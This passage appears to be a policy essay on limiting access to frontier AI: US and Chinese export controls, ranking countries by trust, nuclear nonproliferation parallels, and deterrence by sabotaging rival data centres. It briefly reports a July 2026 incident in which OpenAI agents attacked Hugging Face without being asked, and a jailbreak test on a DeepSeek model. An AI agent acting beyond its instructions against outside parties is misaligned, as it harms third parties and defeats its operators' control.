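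| 26 to 30 June | No change | No licence for listed US institutions, their foreign staff or Anthropic's |
| From 30 June | No licence; the public regains access on 1 July | No licence; only partners that Anthropic admits may use it |

Mythos 5 was still restricted in practice in July, as some reports say, but not because of the June order. Anthropic had never offered that version to the public. As of 30 June, it had restored access for a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about other domestic and foreign partners. Access to both models was back the next day, according to a brief update. The remaining restriction was therefore Anthropic's own vetting, in which the US government was closely involved.

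### China's draft limits

By then, China was considering its own limits. In July, Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* relayed a Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month discussing them with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies. The limits might cover both closed and open-weight models. Two sources said Chinese officials feared the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software.

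On 16 October 2026, China published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports, with comments due by 15 November. It had not adopted the draft as of 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Only an interim registration rule is in force, which requires a Chinese company to tell the ministry before it sells one of the listed technologies abroad, licenses it to a foreign user or comes under foreign ownership.

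China's draft would require a company to get a licence before exporting the weights, source code or architecture of a model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that four released Chinese models had passed the parameter threshold but none had reached the compute threshold, since the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Biden administration's rule on exporting weights used the same compute threshold, and the United States formally repealed that rule a month after China published its draft.

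The draft is almost the reverse of Lutnick's order. A company would need a licence to install a restricted Chinese model on servers abroad, but foreigners could use the model over the internet without one. China would keep control of the technology while selling access to it, and Chinese companies would not need to check users' nationality. The rules would still apply to a company that moved abroad. ChinaTalk connects this provision to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. Chinese authorities then had the deal reversed.

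One of the ministry's stated aims is to prevent misuse. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a spokesperson warning that non-state actors could attack critical infrastructure and defence industries. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code for such attacks, and of techniques for creating microbes with dangerous new properties by altering existing ones. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft is not directed at any specific country, so it would treat Pakistan and the United States the same way.

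However, the draft exempts technology that is already public, including open-weight models, and suggests automatic approval for some further open releases. This makes more sense as a way to protect Chinese companies' trade secrets while keeping the foreign users that open models attract than as a way to keep weapons from terrorists. Terrorists could download a published model but would rarely be able to buy a private one.

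### How good a guide is nationality?

An identity rule can be judged with the cost formula used earlier for vetting applicants. Suppose the barred group makes up a share *f* of all applicants, and its members are *r* times as likely as the others to mean harm. The rule then stops this share of the dangerous applicants:

*f* · *r* ÷ (*f* · *r* + 1 − *f*).

If a tenth of applicants belong to the barred group and they are five times as likely to be dangerous as other applicants, the bar stops about 36 percent of the dangerous people and turns away about 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would stop at least half of the dangerous people only if members of the group were at least nine times as likely to be dangerous. If they are no more likely to be dangerous than other applicants, the bar works no better than rejecting a tenth of applicants at random.

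There is little reason to expect a ratio as high as nine for individuals and small groups. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 to Bruce Ivins, an American scientist at an Army laboratory, who died before any trial. The cult Aum Shinrikyo operated in Japan, a close US ally. An American list of hostile countries would have stopped neither, and a bar on all foreigners would have stopped only the cult.

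State weapons programmes are different because nearly all of a rival's programme is in the rival's territory or under its companies' control, so *r* is enormous. A government can also usually make its own citizens and firms cooperate, whatever their personal intentions. An identity rule therefore suits weapons that give one state an advantage over another much better than those that let a few people cause mass destruction. But it works only while the rival lacks an equivalent of its own. Business Standard, in an opinion column on the June order, calls it a stringent assumption that the technology will not leak and that nobody will copy it.

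The harm from excluding foreigners also depends on what they would have done with the capability. In cybersecurity, many of them would have repaired software. Banks in Seoul and Frankfurt use many of the same programs as banks in Chicago, so when a foreign engineer finds and fixes a flaw, Americans can be safer too. Axios reported that the shutdown set back the cyber defences of allies around the world, and the first easing of it did little for them because the exempted institutions were American.

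The bar may also have encouraged other countries to build their own AI because they could no longer rely on access to American models. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed to secure its own AI. If they succeed, there will be more frontier developers, and the United States will have no power to shut down their models.

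## Favouring allies and democracies

Anthropic already refused customers in China, so most of the foreigners who lost access to its models in June 2026 lived in countries friendly to the United States, or at least not hostile. A government can avoid cutting off such people by sorting countries by which side they are on or by how they are governed. These two criteria admit different countries, although phrases such as "democratic allies" and "the free world" combine them.

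### Two criteria that admit different countries

A rule based on alignment admits countries that side with the supplier, usually because they depend on it for defence, while a rule based on democracy admits countries whose people can vote their government out. If the United States is the supplier, Britain and Japan pass both tests and North Korea fails both. The United Arab Emirates hosts American forces and buys American chips, but its people do not choose their rulers. South Africa has free elections but has held naval exercises with Russia and China. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO in 1949, and South Korea and Taiwan were under authoritarian rule for decades while the United States protected them.

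The criteria also guard against different dangers. Alignment is meant to ensure that nobody turns the weapon on the supplier. It is relative to the supplier, so China could apply the same rule and admit Russia and Pakistan. A friendly monarchy may also pass that test easily and still use AI to hunt down its own dissidents. Democracy is meant to protect those dissidents too, and foreigners generally, on the theory that voters, courts and newspapers restrain a government.

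Organisations that measure democracy disagree about hard cases. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden has called India an electoral autocracy since 2021, while the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy. A supplier that wants to include India will prefer the Economist Intelligence Unit's classification.

### The argument for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for favouring democracies in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar case in essays since October 2024, when he called for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. Their conclusion depends on several premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

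The most basic argument is that superintelligence would determine who wins wars. Aschenbrenner draws an analogy to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq at least 20,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive, even against a nuclear power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

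Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat is no evidence that a technological lead can overcome nuclear deterrence, which Fearon doubts. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and logistics also matter. Aschenbrenner would answer that AI will run the factories too, but that prediction depends on progress in robotics as well as in models.

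The argument also assumes that a rival could catch up, because otherwise there is no need to race. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could make good enough chips in quantity, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal American algorithms. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is more confident about the American lead in chips. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and it attributes China's closeness to talent, loopholes in export controls, and distillation of American models. If Aschenbrenner was right that China could make its own chips, guarding secrets matters most, whereas Anthropic's figures suggest that chip controls would be more effective.

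Aschenbrenner and Amodei also think it matters who leads. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and both men fear that obedient machines would remove this limit for good. Aschenbrenner adds that he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a system that can correct its errors. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including by implication his own. Democracies come second because they have the capability, so the ranking does not divide countries simply into good and bad. Amodei would still arm democracies "within limits".

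A lead is also supposed to make AI development safer. Aschenbrenner argues that democracies with a two-year lead could use some of that time to make their systems controllable, whereas with a two-month lead, fear of losing would drive them through the most dangerous period without stopping. Anthropic thinks that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting now, but estimates that the best American models were only "several months ahead" in May 2026, or perhaps a little more.

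If the rival keeps advancing at the same speed, the leader can delay by no more than its lead before the rival catches up. Stopping for six months uses up a six-month lead, and so does working at half speed for a year. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of several months is too short for that. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei recognises this limit on pacing by democracies alone. The leader can delay for longer if the rival advances mainly by copying, because the rival then slows down when the leader does.

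A country that leads in AI won't necessarily use its lead to improve safety. Anthropic has some evidence that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones: an American government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. But an American incident persuaded Amodei to call for slower development. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was ahead of its Chinese competitors at the time, but a national lead doesn't free a company from domestic competition, and OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic and Google.

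The last premise concerns the order of events. Aschenbrenner considers an early treaty fanciful, because if a few months' lead is decisive, whoever cheats wins. He wants the United States to win first and then offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for non-proliferation and safety rules. Amodei wants a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking tools and deny them to adversaries. It would start with like-minded democracies and admit less aligned countries that met its standards, ideally until every country belonged. His September plan adds global coordination, including with authoritarian governments as far as possible, and does not require the steps to happen in strict order.

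These premises begin to conflict, because the more decisive the lead, the stronger the rival's reason to attack before it is complete. Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives for a first strike would be tremendous. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a *Current Affairs* article, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself because another's defensive preparations look like aggression. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), arguing that only machines would win such a race. His objection is strong to the extent that nobody knows how to control what the winner builds.

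The practical difficulty is how China is likely to respond. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Aschenbrenner's deal would come when China already knew it had lost, and China might then sign it or conclude that sabotage was its last chance.

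A review from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the June proposals as partly a way for Anthropic to strengthen its market position. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, and a Chinese university has an interest in the matter too, but neither interest determines whether the argument is sound.

Even if every premise holds, the argument supports only keeping one powerful autocracy from getting ahead, which is a narrower goal than its slogans imply. It doesn't support rationing chips for Poland, and it has little bearing on a cult that wants a pathogen, except that coalition members could share intelligence about such groups and guard their models better.

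### The Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the most complete plan for ranking the world's countries by trust. It divided them into three tiers, and companies were to comply from 15 May. The quantities below are in H100s, the most widely used AI chip at the time.

| Tier | Who was in it | What buyers there could get |
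|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No cap for companies based in the tier and using the chips there |
| Middle | Most other countries, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 per country through 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement; about 320,000 for each company that passed a security review |
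| Bottom | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Practically none |

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards a middle-tier country's cap, so the cap would rarely have affected universities and hospitals. Large American cloud companies could earn a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

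Every government in the top tier was democratic, but many democracies were left out. Nor was the tier reserved for US allies or open to all of them. It included Ireland, which is neutral, but excluded 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Portugal, a founder, and Poland, which hosts thousands of American troops. The list better matches the countries that Washington trusted to control exports and whose help it needed with the supply chain. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all make chips or chipmaking equipment.

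American officials created the middle tier because they feared smuggling through third countries and the construction of enormous data centres in places, especially the Gulf, where the United States would have less control. The caps were better suited to the second problem. Fifty thousand H100s running at full speed could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the Framework also controlled model weights, in a little over three weeks. A middle-tier country could therefore have trained a model as large as any then public, but it could not have become one of the main places where the world's AI runs.

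Middle-tier governments objected to the ranking as much as to the numbers. Polish ministers asked why a loyal ally should need permission. The European Union had ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle, although goods are supposed to circulate freely within its single market. A company in Warsaw could still have rented chips in Frankfurt. Two European commissioners protested that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Microsoft warned that middle-tier countries would turn to China for a reliable supplier.

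The Trump administration agreed with much of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the Framework, citing the burden on American firms and the damage to relations with dozens of countries. So nobody learned how well the tiers would have worked. Supporters could say the caps were generous and the security reviews would have improved data centres everywhere. But about 150 countries were asked to accept a lower rank in public, and most were offered nothing new in return.

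### What replaced the tiers

Bilateral deals came first. The same week, President Trump toured the Gulf and announced large AI projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips for a state-backed company in each country. Both countries are monarchies, and both had been in the middle tier. BIS moved the Emirates to its most trusted group in July 2026, although the country would have failed any test of democracy.

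The administration has also built a coalition, but it differs from Amodei's. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to chips. Early participants included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and Britain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, and India followed in February. Members can contribute resources such as capital, ore or factories, but they do not have to hold elections. The declaration does not oblige the United States to sell members any particular chip, and the rule of November 2026 still requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore.

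The United States has meanwhile loosened one part of its policy towards China and tightened others. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December Trump said he would permit sales of the much stronger H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and more memory. Exporters could thus apply to sell an adversary chips that the Framework would have rationed for Poland, an ally.

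Few of these chips have reached China, mostly because of Beijing. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (September 2026) reports that China has avoided the H200 in order to develop its own industry. It adds that the administration had held back from harsher measures against smuggling and distillation, partly because China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American missiles and drones need. The November rule on renting chips abroad closed one gap that Chinese companies had used. Amodei urged democracies in September to keep their lead "as large as possible". He had earlier compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

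By late 2026, American policy does not consistently favour either allies or democracies. A partner with money or minerals can do well whether or not it is a democracy, and the treatment of a rival varies with the state of trade talks. This approach is more flexible than three fixed tiers and gives Washington more to bargain with, but it leaves middle-sized countries with little idea what they will be allowed to buy in two years. Those countries can also turn to Chinese suppliers. When Huawei bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government, Washington rushed to put together a counteroffer.

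### An exemption for a friend

Nuclear suppliers have already made an exception for a favoured country, India. Since 1992 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless it put all its nuclear facilities under inspection, which India refused to do. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civilian nuclear trade anyway. The Group, which works by consensus, exempted India in September 2008, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for tougher terms.

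India promised to separate its civilian and military nuclear programmes, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and continue its moratorium on testing. It kept its weapons and did not have to open the other eight reactors to inspectors. Supporters cited India's democracy and its clean record on nuclear exports. The United States also wanted a counterweight to China, which would have been a good reason to court India even if it were not a democracy.

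The United States had named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally in 2004, a status India did not have. But when Pakistan asked for the same deal as India, Bush refused, saying that the two countries had different needs and histories. Formal alliance therefore counted for less than India's strategic value and Pakistan's conduct, since Khan had sold centrifuge technology from Pakistan. Pakistan was also under military rule at the time, so the effect of democracy cannot be separated from these other factors.

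The exemption set a harmful precedent, because if one supplier can exempt a friendly country, others will want to do the same. China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan without asking the Group for a waiver, claiming that an older contract covered them. The same could happen with AI, with each great power declaring its own partners responsible.

### Why great powers disarm their friends

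Exemptions of this kind are rare. More often, the United States has tried to stop its allies from building nuclear weapons. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) uses archival records to study West Germany, which wanted at least the option of nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. He argues that the United States ended this ambition by threatening to withdraw its protection if West Germany went its own way, and that protection alone had not been enough. West Germany needed American troops to defend itself against the Soviet Union. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. The United States used similar pressure on South Korea in the 1970s and on Taiwan twice.

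The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a country able to send forces anywhere has reason to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons even to its friends, because it loses some freedom of action whenever another country gets the bomb. In *Force or Friendship?* (2014), he examined the policies of great powers from 1945 to 2000 and found more support for this explanation than for the idea that states object to proliferation only among their enemies. States too weak to use force against a country anyway have been more willing to help it get the bomb.

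If Kroenig is right, we would expect the United States to prefer allies that use American AI over allies that build their own equivalent. The Framework's requirement that American cloud companies keep half their computing power at home fits this prediction, but a wish to protect jobs and secrets would explain it equally well. Allies may also conclude that the United States has this preference and start building their own AI.

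Pressure worked best when the patron offered something in return. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, recalls that the CIA listed ten potential nuclear powers after India's test in 1974, but that only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to acquire weapons. He credits mutually reinforcing security guarantees, export controls and threats of sanctions or force, and above all a norm against acquisition. Allies had to give up nuclear ambitions to get the guarantees. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber (2014) found in a statistical study that states with a guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire the bomb. France is the famous exception. It belonged to NATO but built the bomb because Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris.

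A security guarantee would give an ally some of what it wants from AI. If Japan feared a Chinese cyberweapon, an American promise to share defences could be worth more than a Japanese copy of the weapon, and Amodei's coalition includes mutual defence of this kind. But while West Germany didn't need a bomb to run its hospitals and car factories, a country that gives up frontier AI may also give up growth, so its patron would have to guarantee access to models as well as protection. After the order of June 2026, such a promise needs more than a public announcement to back it.

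### Do democracies handle super weapons better?

The evidence on nuclear weapons only partly supports favouring democracies. In *Making It Personal* (2014), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks re-examined earlier findings that a country's type of government hardly affects whether it seeks the bomb. Those studies mostly placed countries on a single scale from autocracy to democracy. Way and Weeks separated personalist dictatorships, which one man dominates, from those in which a party or a group of officers can restrain the leader. They compared countries year by year, controlling for threats, wealth and other influences, and found that personalist dictatorships were substantially more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons. Leaders of these dictatorships have more to fear from being overthrown and fewer colleagues able to restrain them.

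That result suggests drawing the line between personal dictatorships and other governments, rather than between democracies and the rest. Several democracies have sought the bomb, and the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel all got it. A rule against personal dictatorships would cover fewer countries and fit the evidence better, but officials would find it harder to apply, because a collective leadership can turn into one-man rule without any change to the constitution.

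In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (2009), Michael Horowitz examined whether states behave differently as they gain experience with nuclear weapons. He studied militarised disputes since 1945 and whether the challenged country responded with force or threats of its own. New nuclear powers behaved more assertively than old ones, and the effect faded over time. Experience may partly be a proxy for other things that come with time, such as safer command systems and rivals who have learned where the limits are.

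In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged an earlier study, which had implied that two nuclear-armed states were millions of times less likely to fight a war with each other than other pairs of states. Using methods they considered better suited to such rare events, they found no significant difference. Pairs in which only one state had the bomb saw more low-level conflict but not more war. They think this is because states widen their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons, and so quarrel with countries they used to leave alone.

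Neither of these studies is mainly about democracy, and together they suggest that a state that acquires nuclear weapons may become more assertive whatever its type of government. They cover at most ten nuclear states, and the only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, were ordered by a democracy fighting a total war. These are too few cases to show much about how a type of government handles such weapons.

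Some of these findings apply to AI better than others. Choosing to build a bomb reveals something about a state's leaders, but a state that builds a large data centre may want only cheaper translation, so the kind of regime that seeks AI will be less distinctive. Way and Weeks's explanation may apply more strongly to AI, because a personal dictator who worries about coups would value loyal machines even more than a bomb. Horowitz's result is a reason to worry about the first years with a new capability, but when models change every few months, states may not have the same weapon long enough to become experienced with it.

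### Friends who change, leak or misuse

Weapons can outlast the alliances under which they were supplied. In 1967 the United States gave Iran a research reactor and highly enriched fuel because the Shah was an ally. After the 1979 revolution, a hostile government controlled both. The usual proposal is for suppliers to lend access rather than give the technology away. An American company can stop serving a model to a country in an afternoon, and a licence can expire unless officials renew it. This works well for cloud access and tolerably for chips, which age quickly, but it fails for model weights and for any weapon the ally has already designed with the model's help. It also makes the ally's position less secure, which drives it to build its own systems.

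Allies also leak. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, and Khan's centrifuge designs came from the Netherlands. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Each additional partner adds to the risk. If 18 partners hold a copy of the same weights, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

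1 − 0.98¹⁸,

or about 30 percent. The reply is that the supplier leaks as well, as Theodore Hall did at Los Alamos, and that partners can be made to meet security standards before they receive anything. Both points are fair. They argue for sharing access and chips before weights, since a smuggled shipment of chips supplies one buyer, while a stolen file can supply everyone.

The third objection is that an elected government may itself misuse the weapon. Current Affairs describes the American military, which Amodei wants to equip, as the most lethal in the world. It points out that the military's commander had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. Amodei replies that autocracies will have such tools anyway and only comparable tools can stop them. He would therefore let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries.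 He rules out mass surveillance and propaganda at home and urges great caution with fully autonomous weapons, partly because a handful of people could use them to seize power from within.

This reply deals better with repression at home than with aggression abroad. A democracy can attack its neighbour without coming to resemble a surveillance state, and its voters may approve of the war. The coalition that Amodei proposed in his June essay would require members to reject AI-powered repression. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes another proposal in the same essay, which would let governments block a model that independent assessors judged too dangerous. Neither provision would stop an elected leader from using an approved weapon against a country outside the coalition.

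## Intent, conduct and whether an actor can be deterred

An elected leader who might use an approved weapon against a neighbour will often hold back if the neighbour, or its protector, can retaliate hard enough. Where this deterrence works, other states may not need to deny the leader the weapon. A restriction can therefore depend on what an actor wants and whether threats would deter it, rather than on its nationality, alliances or constitution.

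### The case for two treatments

*Superintelligence Strategy* builds its policy on this idea. Hendrycks and colleagues would constrain the intent of great powers with the threat of sabotage, and deny the capability itself to terrorists and small pariah states, their "rogue actors", by tracking chips, guarding model weights and having AI companies block malicious use. Their reasoning can be reconstructed in four steps:

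1. A threat restrains an actor only if the actor has something to lose, others can find it afterwards, and it weighs the consequences before acting.
2. Great powers meet these conditions, and nobody could keep the technology from them anyway.
3. Terrorists, and perhaps some pariah states, fail at least one of the conditions.
4. If threats cannot restrain an actor who could kill on a vast scale, others must keep the means out of its hands.

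The first step amounts to a simple inequality. Let *B* be what an attacker expects to gain, *L* what retaliation would cost it, and *s* the probability that the victim identifies it and retaliates. A calculating attacker holds back when

*s* · *L* > *B*.

*L* is close to zero if the attacker has nothing to lose, and *s* is close to zero if nobody can find the attacker. A fanatic may value the attack so highly that no punishment outweighs it, or may never compare the two.

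The second step combines two separate claims, one about how easily an actor can be deterred and one about how easily it can be excluded. Switzerland is easy to deter and easy to exclude, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave it alone only because nobody suspects it of anything. A great power whose ruler expects to lose everything soon may be neither, and the division then offers little protection.

### A cult, a pariah and an unknown attacker

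Aum Shinrikyo met more of the conditions for deterrence than one might expect, even though it looks like the clearest case for denial. Japan had registered it as a religious corporation in 1989, and it had a compound near Mount Fuji, businesses that the police could seize, and leaders who could be imprisoned or executed. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people, partly to stop judges from ruling against it in a land dispute. The police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims, so the cult had reason to think it could escape blame. By March 1995 it expected a police raid, and it attacked the Tokyo subway partly to disrupt that raid. The prospect of punishment came too late to restrain the cult and probably hastened the attack.

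Deterrence failed partly because the police had not linked Aum to the first attack, and partly because its leader, Shoko Asahara, was prophesying an apocalyptic war. Neither could be learned from the cult's legal status. The United States did not list Aum as a foreign terrorist organisation until October 1997, so a rule that excluded only listed terrorists would not have barred it at any point while it was arming. To keep a capability from the next such group, a supplier has to restrict access to people who pass a check. This would wrongly deny far more people than one would expect from a policy aimed at "rogue actors".

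North Korea fits the argument poorly in a different way. Other countries know where to retaliate, and its ruling family has a country to lose. It has not invaded the South again since 1953, which suggests that it can be deterred from a major war. Smaller offences are harder to deter. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Other countries already trade so little with North Korea that more sanctions would do it little harm, and nobody would start a nuclear war over a theft. *L* is therefore small for that kind of offence, although it is enormous for an invasion.

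Whether an actor can be deterred depends on the act. The better reason to keep dangerous AI from North Korea is that it might use AI for crimes not serious enough to provoke a war, or sell a weapon to others. American intelligence officials concluded that it had helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea is also small enough that suppliers can deny it chips at little cost to themselves.

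The third case is a state that nobody can identify. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware disrupted the organisers' network. Its code contained false clues that pointed to North Korean hackers. Security researchers exposed the deception within weeks, but the United States did not charge six Russian military intelligence officers until October 2020. A government that retaliated on the basis of the false clues would have hit the wrong country. Russia has much to lose and is able to calculate, so it meets the first and third conditions, but a weapon that hides its user removes the second.

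The argument therefore implies that others should deny Russia the means, but according to the second step they cannot. Better forensics can raise *s*, and better defences can lower *B*. Without these improvements, the argument supports restricting untraceable weapons no matter who holds them, because even a state that is easy to deter from a missile attack may feel free to use a weapon that nobody can trace.

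### Threatening a rival's data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues call the great-power half of their scheme mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state came close to superintelligence alone, its rivals would fear that it would either control the system and dominate them, or lose control and endanger everyone. They would therefore threaten to disrupt the project, first by covertly degrading its training runs and, as a last resort, by physically attacking its data centres. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, extends the list to assassinating researchers and using nuclear weapons against AI infrastructure, with each step much less likely than the one before.

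The threat of sabotage works only while AI projects remain vulnerable to it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want data centres far from cities, some transparency between rivals, and security that stops terrorists and disloyal employees but need not stop a superpower's spies. This compromise makes the scheme's other aim, keeping AI from terrorists, somewhat harder to achieve. A spy who can get in to corrupt a model may also be able to copy its weights, and terrorists may get the copy if his own service guards it badly.

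MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show the difference. A nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize exceeds

(*I* + (1 − *π*) · *D*) ÷ *π*,

where *π* is the probability that the strike disarms the rival, *D* the destruction if it fails, and *I* a fixed cost of acting. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, the prize must be worth 910 if the strike has a 10 percent chance of success, but only about 12 if it has a 90 percent chance. A rival that can surely retaliate makes *π* tiny and the required prize immense. In the model's race to AGI, the loser cannot retaliate at all, because whoever finishes first with an obedient system dominates completely. Sabotage could still restrain the leader, but it has to come before the finish.

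Several critics doubt that the threat would restrain anyone. Wildeford and Delaney (April 2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, while AI development has no equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully autonomous AI research is a usable line, and that a vague line can deter too. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. But in 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had already got into the networks of critical infrastructure, apparently to prepare for a future conflict. The vague threat may have prevented an attack, but it did not prevent preparations for one, and a threat meant to stop superintelligence would have to prevent the preparations.

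Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, since sabotage ruins a training run whoever carries it out. They are right about the damage, but the victim will still guess who did it, and a wrong guess could start a conflict with a state that did nothing.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a more basic difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND. They argue that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or its rivals sabotage it, so it might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing would leave the state worse off than halting, because it would have to spend heavily on hardening its data centres, which would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures against it. This gives the state a reason to halt,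 but it also makes the scheme depend on rivals being willing to escalate against a nuclear power.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war over a rival's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a data centre that trains models looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

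That is hard to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (August 2025) warns that a state may miss a decisive advance, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack needlessly. These are false admission and false denial again, except that a false denial now means sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI could improve itself so fast, within days or weeks, that rivals would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They add that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would help. Their point about races is fair, but governments have yet to set up the inspections.

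Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes will be the only threat left, and the situation will be dangerously unstable. A state can also stop being deterrable if its government already expects to lose everything, because retaliation then adds little to *L*. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that Russia, whose AI programme is weak, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

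Delaney estimates the odds, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 percent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that a plan can be likely to fail even when each step is more likely than not to succeed.

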